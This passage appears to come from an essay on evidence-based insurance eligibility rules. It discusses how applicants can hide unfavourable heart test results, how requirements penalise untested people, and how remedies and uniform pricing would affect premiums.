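This guarantee fails when the system treats a lack of evidence as proof that something is false. Suppose an insurer accepts anyone who has not shown an abnormal heart trace. A patient with an abnormal trace can get in by hiding it. If the rule instead requires a signed normal trace from the past year, hiding the abnormal one doesn't help. A patient with both would still get in, because this kind of rule cannot count the abnormal trace against them. The insurer could prevent this by requiring the result of one particular test, such as the most recent, provided the hospital signs a statement of which test that is.

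Gallo allows "not" when the system can check the fact directly or when its information is known to be complete. "No abnormal trace" is a safe condition if the insurer has a complete, authenticated list of the patient's tests, but not if the patient supplies the list.

Soundness also requires more than a valid signature, because a false signed record would satisfy the rule too.

### People who were never tested

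A rule that requires a normal heart trace excludes everyone who has never been tested. Suppose that in each of two towns, 80% of people would have a normal trace if tested, but 90% of people in the first town have been tested and only 40% in the second. Then 72% of people in the first town would meet the requirement and 32% in the second, although the two towns are equally healthy.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, whom they compare to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if people could be accepted without revealing any data, anyone could be accepted by withholding all their data.

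The insurer can reduce the effect by accepting several kinds of evidence, such as a heart trace or an exercise test. Each must be a reasonable guide on its own, because applicants will choose the one that makes them look healthiest. The insurer could also pay for tests, which would help people who lacked access but not those who would rather not know their result. Comparing acceptance rates between groups with different testing rates would show how much of the problem remains.

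Another remedy would be for a health service with complete records to sign a statement that a person has never had the test. In the earlier example, the fifty untested people could then prove they had not had it and pay $300 instead of $343. But tested people who withheld their results could no longer pass as untested, so unravelling would start again and those at $500 would end up paying $500.

To give patients a right to withhold results without making untested people pay for it, the law would have to limit how insurers may treat people who report no results. It could require a single price for everybody, $300 in this example. People whose tests predict $100 in claims would then pay three times their expected cost, and some might not buy insurance.
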